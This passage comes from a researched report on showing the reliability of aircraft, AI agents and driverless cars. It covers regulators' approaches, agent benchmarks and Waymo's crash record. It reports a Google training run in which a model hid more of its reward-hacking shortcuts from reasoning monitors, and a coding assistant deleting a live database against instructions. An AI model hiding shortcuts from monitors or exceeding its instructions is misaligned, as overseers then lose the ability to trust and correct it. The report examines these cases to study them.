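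Concorde's record would still be poor if the counts were corrected, because one fatal crash in 100,000 flights is a rate of ten per million. But a single crash is weak evidence of the true rate. Concorde's recorded rate was zero until the Paris crash. If an ordinary airliner has a true rate of one fatal crash per million flights, it has about a 10% chance of at least one in its first 100,000.

Concorde's design is more informative. Its engines shared housings in pairs, which the rules forbid on other airliners and which Downer lists as a contributing factor in the crash. Regulators withdrew the aircraft's certificate and kept it grounded for more than a year while engineers modified it. Downer thinks regulators would probably not have approved Concorde in the first place if the British and French governments had not invested so much in it.

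Even the 737 has not flown enough hours to show that a single critical system meets the permitted rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If its 232 million flights averaged an hour and a half, they total about 350 million hours. A system that never failed catastrophically in that time could still have a true rate of one failure in 116 million hours, almost nine times the permitted rate. Downer's claim that service data have confirmed the billion-hour calculations can therefore be true only of an average over many critical systems or several types of aircraft, and taking that average assumes that they are alike.

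### The 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was the latest version of an airliner that had been flying for 50 years. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the angle was too steep. It relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly triggered the software on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months.

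The older 737s had a long record, but none of it was with this software controlling the aircraft. A regulator therefore has to judge how similar a new design is to the old one function by function. Downer points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny of a "new" design than of a "light modification", but can never define a light modification perfectly. Because a modification is cheaper to approve, manufacturers also have a reason to keep extending an old design and to present each change as small. A preference for familiar designs can therefore hide a new hazard.

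Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings and sees them as a sign that Boeing's culture has declined. He says the same of an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a MAX 9 in flight, apparently because workers had not fitted its bolts. Even if a design has a good record, the factory may stop building it properly.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes his theory hard to disprove. If a crash of a novel aircraft counts as evidence against novelty, and a crash of a familiar one is blamed on its maker, no crash can count against the theory. A fairer test would have engineers rate the novelty of each change before anyone knew the outcome, and then compare failure rates. Interviews after an accident cannot replace those ratings, because people who know how a design turned out may describe it as more or less radical than they thought at the time.

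### Technologies without a similar ancestor

Downer concludes more broadly that aviation has no general method for making complex systems reliable. Its engineers learned how to make one kind of aircraft reliable, and anyone with a fundamentally different design would have to start almost from the beginning.

Downer applies this argument to nuclear reactors. About 400 were operating in 2011, of several basic types, and builders adapted each reactor to its site. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said the accidents did not reflect on other reactors because their designs were too different. Downer answers that, by the same logic, years without an accident at one kind of reactor are little evidence of another kind's safety. He cites an estimate of one serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years, or about one every seven and a half years for 400 reactors, which is far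 more often than regulators had predicted.

A developer with no earlier design to rely on can still gain experience where failures do little harm. McCormick and colleagues suggest starting with jobs such as crop-spraying by pilotless aircraft over fields that farmers keep clear of people. They compare this to how early experience with jet engines eventually persuaded regulators to let twin-engine aircraft fly far from an airport. They also recommend testing a novel system as widely as possible, especially in combinations of conditions where engineers expect no surprises.

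Experience from one use counts toward another only for what the two uses have in common. If a pilotless aircraft sprays empty fields for 100,000 hours without an accident, that is good evidence about its motors and batteries, but very little about how it would behave among tall buildings. McCormick and colleagues see the same difficulty with machine learning. The existing standard for airborne software reflects experience with programs that read sensors and move controls according to written rules, and they consider it unclear how the standard's objectives could apply to software that learns.

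## Tests of machine learning and the standards set for it in aviation

Researchers can test a machine-learning model far more freely than the Navy could test a torpedo. They can give it the same task hundreds of times, reword the instructions or break a tool it depends on. But the results hold only for the tasks they chose, and many published tests involve office work rather than flying. Although such tests are good evidence of how learned systems fail, they are a weak basis for estimating how often one would fail on an aircraft.

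### How reliably AI agents work

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents. The models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

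The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench imitates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

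Their definition of reliability is broader than the usual engineering one. They took four properties from practice in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries and measured each separately from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes.

| Property | What it means | How the researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result each time | Five runs of every task |
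| Robustness | The agent still succeeds when wording or data formats change, or a tool fails | Five rewordings of each task, altered formats, and tool faults injected with a probability of 20% |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence matches its results | The agent rated its confidence after each task |
| Safety | The agent breaks few rules, and none badly | A language model checked the records for violations |

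Two agents can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each completes 60% of its tasks. One always completes the same 60%, so its users can learn which jobs to give it. The other has a 60% chance on every task, so it has only an 8% chance of completing a given task five times in a row. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over many runs, the first agent would score 1 and the second 0.04.

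Accuracy rose quickly over the 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. Reliability rose moderately on the customer-service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, even among the newest models. Models from the three companies had similar scores, which suggests that the problem is not specific to one maker.

Newer models' confidence was closer to their actual success rate, and they broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Most models, old and new, handled tool faults well, yet many still failed when the researchers merely reworded an instruction. Consistency remained low throughout. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task.

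These results have several weaknesses. The study tested only one agent design on each set of tasks. With just 26 customer-service tasks, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of up to eight percentage points, so small differences between models may be due to chance. Using only five runs per task also overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent that succeeds half the time on every task should score 0, but would average 0.2 over five runs. The study also did not cover Gemini 4, which Google has since introduced.

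Even a perfect result on GAIA would fall far short of showing the reliability that aviation needs. An agent that completed all 165 tasks five times would have 825 successes. By the zero-failure bound, it could still fail as often as about once in 275 attempts, and the true limit would be higher because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measurement, even though an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and developers keep writing harder ones. Their argument is weaker for a narrow job on which a model almost never fails. A consistency score adds little there, and the difficulty is the older one of proving that failures are rare enough.

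Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their unreliability because they could check the suggestions before using them. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but would be unacceptable working alone. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, an assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

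### Counting failures in use

Incident reports rarely record how much people used the system, so Pan and colleagues warn against treating a count of incidents as a failure rate. If an agent causes 6 incidents one year and 12 the next while its use grows tenfold, the count doubles but the rate falls by 80%. Pan and colleagues want public registries to record use as well as incidents, with use measured in miles, hours of work or tool calls, depending on the system.

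They also argue that a reliability claim means little unless it specifies what counts as a failure and under what conditions the system will work. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. If a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and refers the question to a person, they count that as a success. This second rule needs a limit, because a system that referred every question would have a perfect record but be useless.

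Some failures have no single faulty component. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant's search software retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. If investigators examine the search software, the model and the technician separately, each may appear to have worked normally.

### Why errors go unrecorded

A model's wrong answer usually looks like a right one, whereas an aircraft's crew know at once when an engine stops. During training, engineers can compare each answer with a label, but in use there is normally no label. If a camera model misses a vehicle on a taxiway, its log will show a picture marked "clear", like thousands of other entries. Nobody learns of the error unless a person looks at the picture, another sensor detects the vehicle or the aircraft hits it.

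A model's stated confidence could direct staff to the answers most worth checking if the model usually reports higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, an ability called discrimination. Calibration alone is not enough. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence for every answer is therefore perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help staff separate right answers from wrong ones.

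Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, and staff have time to check the 1,000 with the lowest confidence scores. If the scores don't discriminate between right and wrong answers, the staff will find only about 50 of the errors. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved in recent models, but on GAIA discrimination had not noticeably improved, and it was worse in some of the newest models.

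Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, often with the help of other software, to find out why a model did something. They have few other ways to explain a failure, but the text does not always match the process that produced the answer.

### A penalty that hid the fault

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google damaged this instrument by accident in one of its training runs. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can sometimes get a high score by a shortcut, such as altering the test meant to check its work, which developers call reward hacking. Google penalised such shortcuts, but mistakenly also applied the penalty to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

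The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

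If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46. The penalty had made a visible fault partly latent, and anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

In a comparable Google run, the penalty could not act on the reasoning, and the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in the affected run. That run was small and never became part of a released model, so its figures are not an estimate of how often models in use conceal shortcuts. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

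The Washington Metro's rule for clearing "ghost" trains off the display could hide real trains in much the same way. To tell whether a correction has worked, a developer needs a measurement that the correction cannot affect, such as an inspection of the finished solutions.

Even a developer who leaves the reasoning alone may not know how far to trust it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning contains. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test that revealed it did not yet exist.

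### Why retraining can break what worked

Retraining can alter many of a model's parameters, so correcting one fault can create another. For example, engineers might retrain a car's pedestrian detector with extra pictures of people pushing bicycles at night. The new model may detect such people but also start to mistake a bicycle on the back of another car for a person, making its own car brake.

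Training causes such side effects because it reduces the total error over the training data, which can fall when the model improves on many cases and gets worse on a few. If engineers train only on the new pictures, the model may lose much of what it learned from the old ones. Training on both together reduces the problem. But training also involves random choices, such as the order of the pictures, so two models trained on the same data will make somewhat different mistakes.

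A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. To measure regressions, engineers run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one, because overall accuracy doesn't show how many there are. If the old version gets 9,500 of 10,000 cases right and the new one gets 9,600, the new version may have corrected 250 errors and introduced 150, and whether that is an improvement depends on what the 150 cases are.

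Comparing two versions of an agent is harder when the agent is inconsistent. Suppose the old and new versions each have an 80% chance of succeeding on any task. If engineers run each version once on every task, then on about 16% of tasks the old version will succeed and the new one will fail, purely by chance. Another 16% will seem to show an improvement. Engineers have to repeat each task many times to tell a real regression from this noise, and they can detect regressions only in situations that somebody thought to test.

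Passing a regression test does not carry the old version's service experience over to the new one either. If 3,000 independent cases reveal no regressions, the new version could still have broken up to one case in 1,000. Frequent updates therefore limit how much service experience can show about reliability. Suppose a fleet flies 20,000 hours a month and its developer replaces the model every month. A month without a failure shows only that the current version fails less often than about once in 6,700 hours. If the developer kept the same model for five years without a failure, the record would support a claim of less than one failure in 400,000 hours.

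Developers may also change an AI system without retraining the model. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the system's instructions, tools or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. If a system modifies itself, they recommend treating each modification it keeps as a new repair that needs its own approval. Airliners, by contrast, have relied on designs that stay stable. A developer who follows the advice will release fewer updates.

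### What European regulators ask for

Aviation engineers usually start from written requirements, derive a design from them, and test each part against them. They then collect the evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risks are tolerable in the intended conditions. The National Academies describe this method and its results. In 2022, the risk of death on a commercial jet was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

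The method fits machine learning poorly because nobody can write down in advance what every runway or pedestrian looks like, so the training data partly replace the requirements. A learned component may also fail without a fault, when it meets a situation it can't handle. Older methods deal mainly with faults, so the National Academies point to a separate standard, ISO 21448, for this danger in road vehicles.

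EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, set out its approach in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators. It sorts systems by how much they do without a person:

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person to analyse information or decide |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions under a person's oversight |
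| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

EASA wants more evidence when the risk is higher and when people rely more on the system. If somebody independently checks everything a software tool produces, the tool may need no separate approval. For a system that affects safety directly, the applicant must define the conditions in which it will work, show that the training data represent those conditions, and test it on new data and unusual cases. The applicant must also explain how it will detect declining performance or changes in the data after the system enters service.

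That last demand addresses the problem of unrecorded errors, but EASA's paper presents it as a question for regulators to ask and prescribes no method. An applicant can detect that the pictures from a camera have changed without knowing any correct answers, but needs someone or something to check the model's answers to detect that they have become worse. EASA also warns that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, since people may trust a system too much or too little.

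EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or work with them. They are general standards, written partly to meet the EU's AI Act, and EASA plans a second proposal to adapt them to particular parts of aviation. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet published its responses. In June it also extended its draft guidance to level 3 systems and reinforcement learning.

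The rules need to be adapted to each field because the same error has different consequences in each. A model that misreads one report in a hundred might be acceptable for sorting maintenance records but disastrous for keeping aircraft apart.

EASA's paper describes cockpit assistance as something developers are exploring, and it names no learned component that is already certified. A cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial was one of the ten finalists in a competition EASA held in September. The system helps crews organise information and compare options, and the company stresses that the pilot still decides.

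### Freezing the model before approval

The FAA acknowledges the same gap in its existing methods, stating on its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". It released its first AI roadmap in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's, as The Air Current noted. The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, and applicants cannot yet use it as a set of approval rules.

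The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI. A learned system finishes its training before approval and stays fixed in service, so engineers can examine the version that will fly. A learning system keeps changing in service, so regulators cannot approve every version and would have to assess the learning process instead. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, quotes the FAA's warning that such a system may adapt in ways that make it perform worse and leave it less safe than it was originally.

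Freezing the model keeps the test evidence valid and lets service experience accumulate on a single design. It also makes behaviour easier to reproduce. Rabanser and colleagues turned off their models' deliberate randomness where they could, but the agents still varied from run to run, partly because other users' work on the same servers can slightly alter the arithmetic. A frozen model running alone on an aircraft computer would avoid that cause of variation.

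The disadvantage of freezing a model is that design flaws take longer to fix. The model keeps repeating its mistakes until its developer has retrained it, tested it and obtained approval again. Freezing also does not prevent distribution shift, since airports repaint markings and put up new buildings while the model stays the same.

The FAA wants to introduce AI step by step, starting where failures do less harm. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the FAA's suggestion to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones, without the safety assurance that a scheduled airliner would need. As with crop-spraying drones, this experience would apply to an airliner only where the model and its surroundings are similar to the airliner's.

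Democrats on the House transportation committee want Congress's audit office to review how the FAA assessed the risks of its new AI-driven air traffic tool, according to *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026).

### The unfinished joint standard

Regulators usually leave the technical detail of approval to industry standards. SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. The committee first analyzed why existing standards could not reliably cover AI. It is now writing a standard (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) on how to develop aircraft systems that contain machine learning and show that they are safe.

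SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. The standard missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Analysis of gaps in existing standards | Published in 2021 |
| Common vocabulary for AI in aviation | Published in December 2024 |
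| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 |
| Worked cases and supporting information | Drafts, due in June 2027 |
| Report on reinforcement learning | Draft, due in June 2027 |

If the committee keeps to the new date, the standard will have taken about seven years. Engineers and regulators have had to agree on what evidence to accept before they could judge whether a system was reliable enough. Progress has also depended on how quickly two standards bodies and their many members can agree. Unlike the delay that followed the 1978 ruling on antilock brakes, this one was not caused by a wave of failures in service.

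Publication would give manufacturers a shared procedure, but each would still have to produce evidence for its own system. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the FAA and EASA have promised to align their approvals and speed up the introduction of automated cockpit technology.

### Letting a simple system take over

Designers can also reduce how much they need to prove about the model by using run-time assurance. The learned system controls the aircraft while a simple monitor checks that the aircraft stays within safe limits. If the aircraft is about to exceed them, the monitor switches control to a simple backup that engineers have verified by conventional methods. The FAA (2024) lists run-time assurance among the research supporting its roadmap.

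A learned system might, for example, steer an aircraft along a runway using a camera. The monitor gets the aircraft's position from satellite navigation, and the backup applies the brakes. If the runway's edge is 20 metres from its centre line, and the aircraft is drifting sideways at 1 metre per second and takes 10 seconds to stop, the monitor has to trigger the backup before the aircraft is 10 metres off the line. A tighter limit would leave a margin for error but cause more unnecessary stops.

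The arrangement can greatly reduce the testing. Suppose the learned system heads for the runway's edge once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop the aircraft once in 10,000 times they are needed. If the two failures are independent, the aircraft leaves the runway once in 10 million hours. Testers would need 30 million hours without a failure to show that rate for a learned system alone. With the backup, they need about 3,000 failure-free hours for the learned system and 30,000 failure-free trials of the monitor and backup.

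The weak point is again the assumption that the monitor and the learned system fail independently. If both used the same camera, one dirty lens could disable them both. Mechanics would also have to test the monitor and backup regularly for latent faults. The calculation is valid only if the trials resemble the situations in which the learned system fails.

The backup also needs a safe action to take. On a runway it can stop the aircraft, but in flight it has to keep the aircraft flying, so engineers have to verify a much more capable backup. The monitor has to recognise danger by a simple rule, such as a distance from the centre line, and detection tasks often have no such rule. If the model's job is to spot people on a taxiway, the monitor needs its own way of spotting them. Radar might detect an object, but a simple program could not reliably tell a person from a signpost.

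## Machine learning in service: driverless cars and military drones

Machine learning now has a long service record in driverless taxis, which it still lacks in airliners. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs cars that use machine learning to interpret what their cameras, radars and laser scanners detect. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes, and Waymo also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can calculate how often its cars crash. Armed forces use machine learning in drones but publish far less about it.

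A service record shows how driverless cars perform on the roads where they are allowed to drive. It is weaker evidence of how they would perform on other roads or with unreleased software.

### How Waymo grew

Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives its driverless mileage for the early years, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the total mileage for the end of 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* and *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) give the number of rides.

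| Date | Scale | Freeways |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74,000 driverless miles in the year, all in Phoenix | None |
| May 2023 | 10,000 rides a week | None |
| 2024 | About 39 million driverless miles in the year | None |
| April 2025 | 250,000 rides a week | No passenger trips |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million driverless miles in total | Passenger trips, which began in California in November |
| November 2026 | More than 500,000 rides a week | Suspended everywhere |

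Waymo therefore spent its first five years of public service on ordinary streets. Most had speed limits of 35 mph or less, and none of its main cities gets much snow. When it did add freeways, it offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 areas.)

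### Building the human baseline

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It also reports that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, about 180 instead of about 1,020. They had been in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58.

Waymo estimates the human figures from police crash records and total mileage for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. NHTSA estimates that police do not hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate by almost half to account for them. It also gives more weight to human crash rates in the areas where its own cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. The resulting baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles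 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

Without the first adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo also finds an 82% reduction in crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, a figure not adjusted for unreported crashes.

The baseline does not account for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it fairly represents the traffic that Waymo's cars replace, but a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat.

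### What outside researchers found

Teoh and his colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers. Their study covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles. Companies were then reporting even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes by driverless Waymos, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

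The results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, it was 4% higher. Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies counted different crashes over different periods, and the IIHS compared Waymo's city driving with human driving across a region that includes Oakland and other surrounding areas, where a mile of driving is probably less risky. The size of the gap shows how much the estimated reduction depends on the choice of baseline.

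Other drivers seem to cause most of the remaining crashes. The IIHS found that in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 reports of more serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

However, the companies write these reports themselves. The IIHS researchers found that nearly all the descriptions had passages blacked out, some entirely. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify the reports of all the driverless-car companies and checked its answers against the forms' tick-box fields. In at least 20 of 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the written description did not mention the deployment. The model's classifications also tended to match the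 company's account of who hit whom.

Empty cars also complicate the comparison with human drivers, because a taxi on its way to pick someone up has nobody inside who could be hurt. About half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS sample had no occupants. Jang compared the share of fairly severe crashes that caused an injury for driverless cars and human drivers, and found that empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by about as much as crashes that caused injuries. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole improvement, but they probably make the injury figures look somewhat better.

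Some researchers want more data than Waymo publishes. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, says he lacks the information to judge whether they are, partly because Waymo controls what it releases. The roboticist Missy Cummings wants to know how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo points to its public crash and location data and to an outside audit of its remote assistance. The IIHS study, published after Zipper's article, partly meets Liu's request for independent analysis, but its mileage figures still come from Waymo.

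Nobody can make a similar calculation for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish enough data to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but not mileage. In June 2025 the agency raised the threshold for reporting damage, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. The IIHS wants the agency to require monthly mileage for each location as well, and to stop companies from blacking out entire crash descriptions.

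### Deaths and the 275-million-mile figure

The data can't yet show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. Waymo acknowledges this and does not report deaths separately.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of about one death per 80 million. But two events are very weak evidence, because a fleet with exactly the average rate would have almost an even chance of at least two deaths over that distance.

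The comparison is also biased against Waymo. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. The national statistics record one crash in 200 miles, but a company that owns one of the cars records one crash in 100 miles. The average American crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so a fleet of perfectly average cars would appear to crash at almost twice the national rate.

At its rate of about 4 million miles a week, Waymo would have passed RAND's 275 million miles in early July 2026. That figure assumes that nobody dies, so passing it did not prove that Waymo's cars were as safe as human drivers. With two deaths, the same method requires about 580 million miles. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), a man died after a car in Dallas struck him in August and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane. This third death raises the requirement to about 710 million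 miles. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock also assumed that the risk is the same on every mile, but Waymo's total mileage combines many versions of its software and at least two generations of equipment. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update. Waymo answers that it tests each new version before release and that safety researchers routinely combine versions, as in studies of automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. Combining versions is a reasonable way to measure what the cars have done so far, but it does not establish the death rate of the version now on the road.

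If Waymo made a major update every month, each version would drive about 17 million miles. Even if nobody died, the 95% upper limit on that version's death rate would be about 17 per 100 million miles, roughly 16 times the human rate that RAND used. To drive 275 million miles on one version at the same pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months, postponing repairs throughout.

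Injuries are a more useful measure than deaths because they are more frequent. At Waymo's current rate, a software version would have about 12 injury crashes in 17 million miles, compared with about 65 for human drivers. An update that made the cars several times more dangerous in ordinary traffic would probably show up in the injury figures within weeks, but one that introduced a rare but deadly fault could go unnoticed for years.

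### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a large power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Many Waymo driverless cars stopped and blocked major intersections.

Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

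This was a common-cause failure. A staff large enough to help cars that run into trouble separately can be far too small when the whole fleet needs help at once. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars normally makes two requests per car per hour, and the staff can answer 4,800 an hour, more than twice the capacity they need. If a power cut makes every car send ten requests an hour, 10,000 arrive each hour and the queue grows by 5,200 an hour.

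Anyone on the street could see the stopped cars, and the failure was easy to explain because Waymo had records of the requests. The company promised an update that would give cars information about a regional power cut so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. The update is harder to test in service, because only another large power cut would show whether the whole fleet can cope.

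Crash statistics are also a poor measure of this kind of failure, because a car that stops and waits has not hit anything. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection may block a fire engine.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo has had more trouble with freeway construction zones. In May 2026 several of its cars drove past signs closing a ramp and into work areas. California restricted Waymo's freeway driving, and the company paused freeway trips nationwide while it made corrections. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It began restoring freeway trips in late July.

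The corrections did not work well enough. Waymo's recall documents list eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. In one, three cars entered an active work zone on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, and the cars hit nothing.

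On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then voluntarily paused freeway trips in its other markets, though it kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. The public learned of the order only on 17 November, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). California's restriction will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

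Waymo also filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. One concerns closed lanes, and the other concerns cars that do not always stay stopped for police officers directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo had dealt with the first problem before it filed that recall, but was still working on a remedy for the second on 30 November.

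| Recall | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | Software update |
| May 2026 | Driving into flood water | Limits on use |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | Corrections that proved inadequate |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | Freeway driving switched off |
| November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | None by 30 November |

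Waymo can carry out a software recall by sending the same update to every car, without anyone having to bring a car to a workshop. This removes the slow installation that delayed so many earlier design fixes. The delay now comes from finding a change that works. Almost six months after the May incidents, Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes. Switching off freeway driving removed the danger at once but, much like BART's rule that kept trains a station apart, it restricted the service without fixing the design.

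Outsiders can be essential to finding such faults. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymos driving past while children were getting on or off, and the school district reported further cases after Waymo updated its software. Cummings suggested that a faulty update might have caused the problem in the first place. Waymo did not respond to that directly, but told Zipper it tests every major update rigorously.

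The crash comparison does not contradict the DMV's finding, because it excludes freeways and the closed-lane incidents caused no crashes. A car can be much safer than human drivers on city streets and still endanger a road crew on a freeway. Waymo lost access to one kind of road, but its much larger business on city streets continued.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main competitor in San Francisco until the night of 2 October 2023. That night, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

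Three weeks later the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what had happened. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise first showed its officials ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the full video. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate later found that its staff had tried to play the whole recording to regulators but had connection problems, and had not pointed out the dragging. NHTSA found that Cruise had also left the dragging out of its crash reports.

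Cruise fixed the design quickly, recalling 950 cars in November 2023 and changing the software so that a car would stay put after such a collision. But it had lost the regulators' trust, and its driverless taxi service never reopened. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition.

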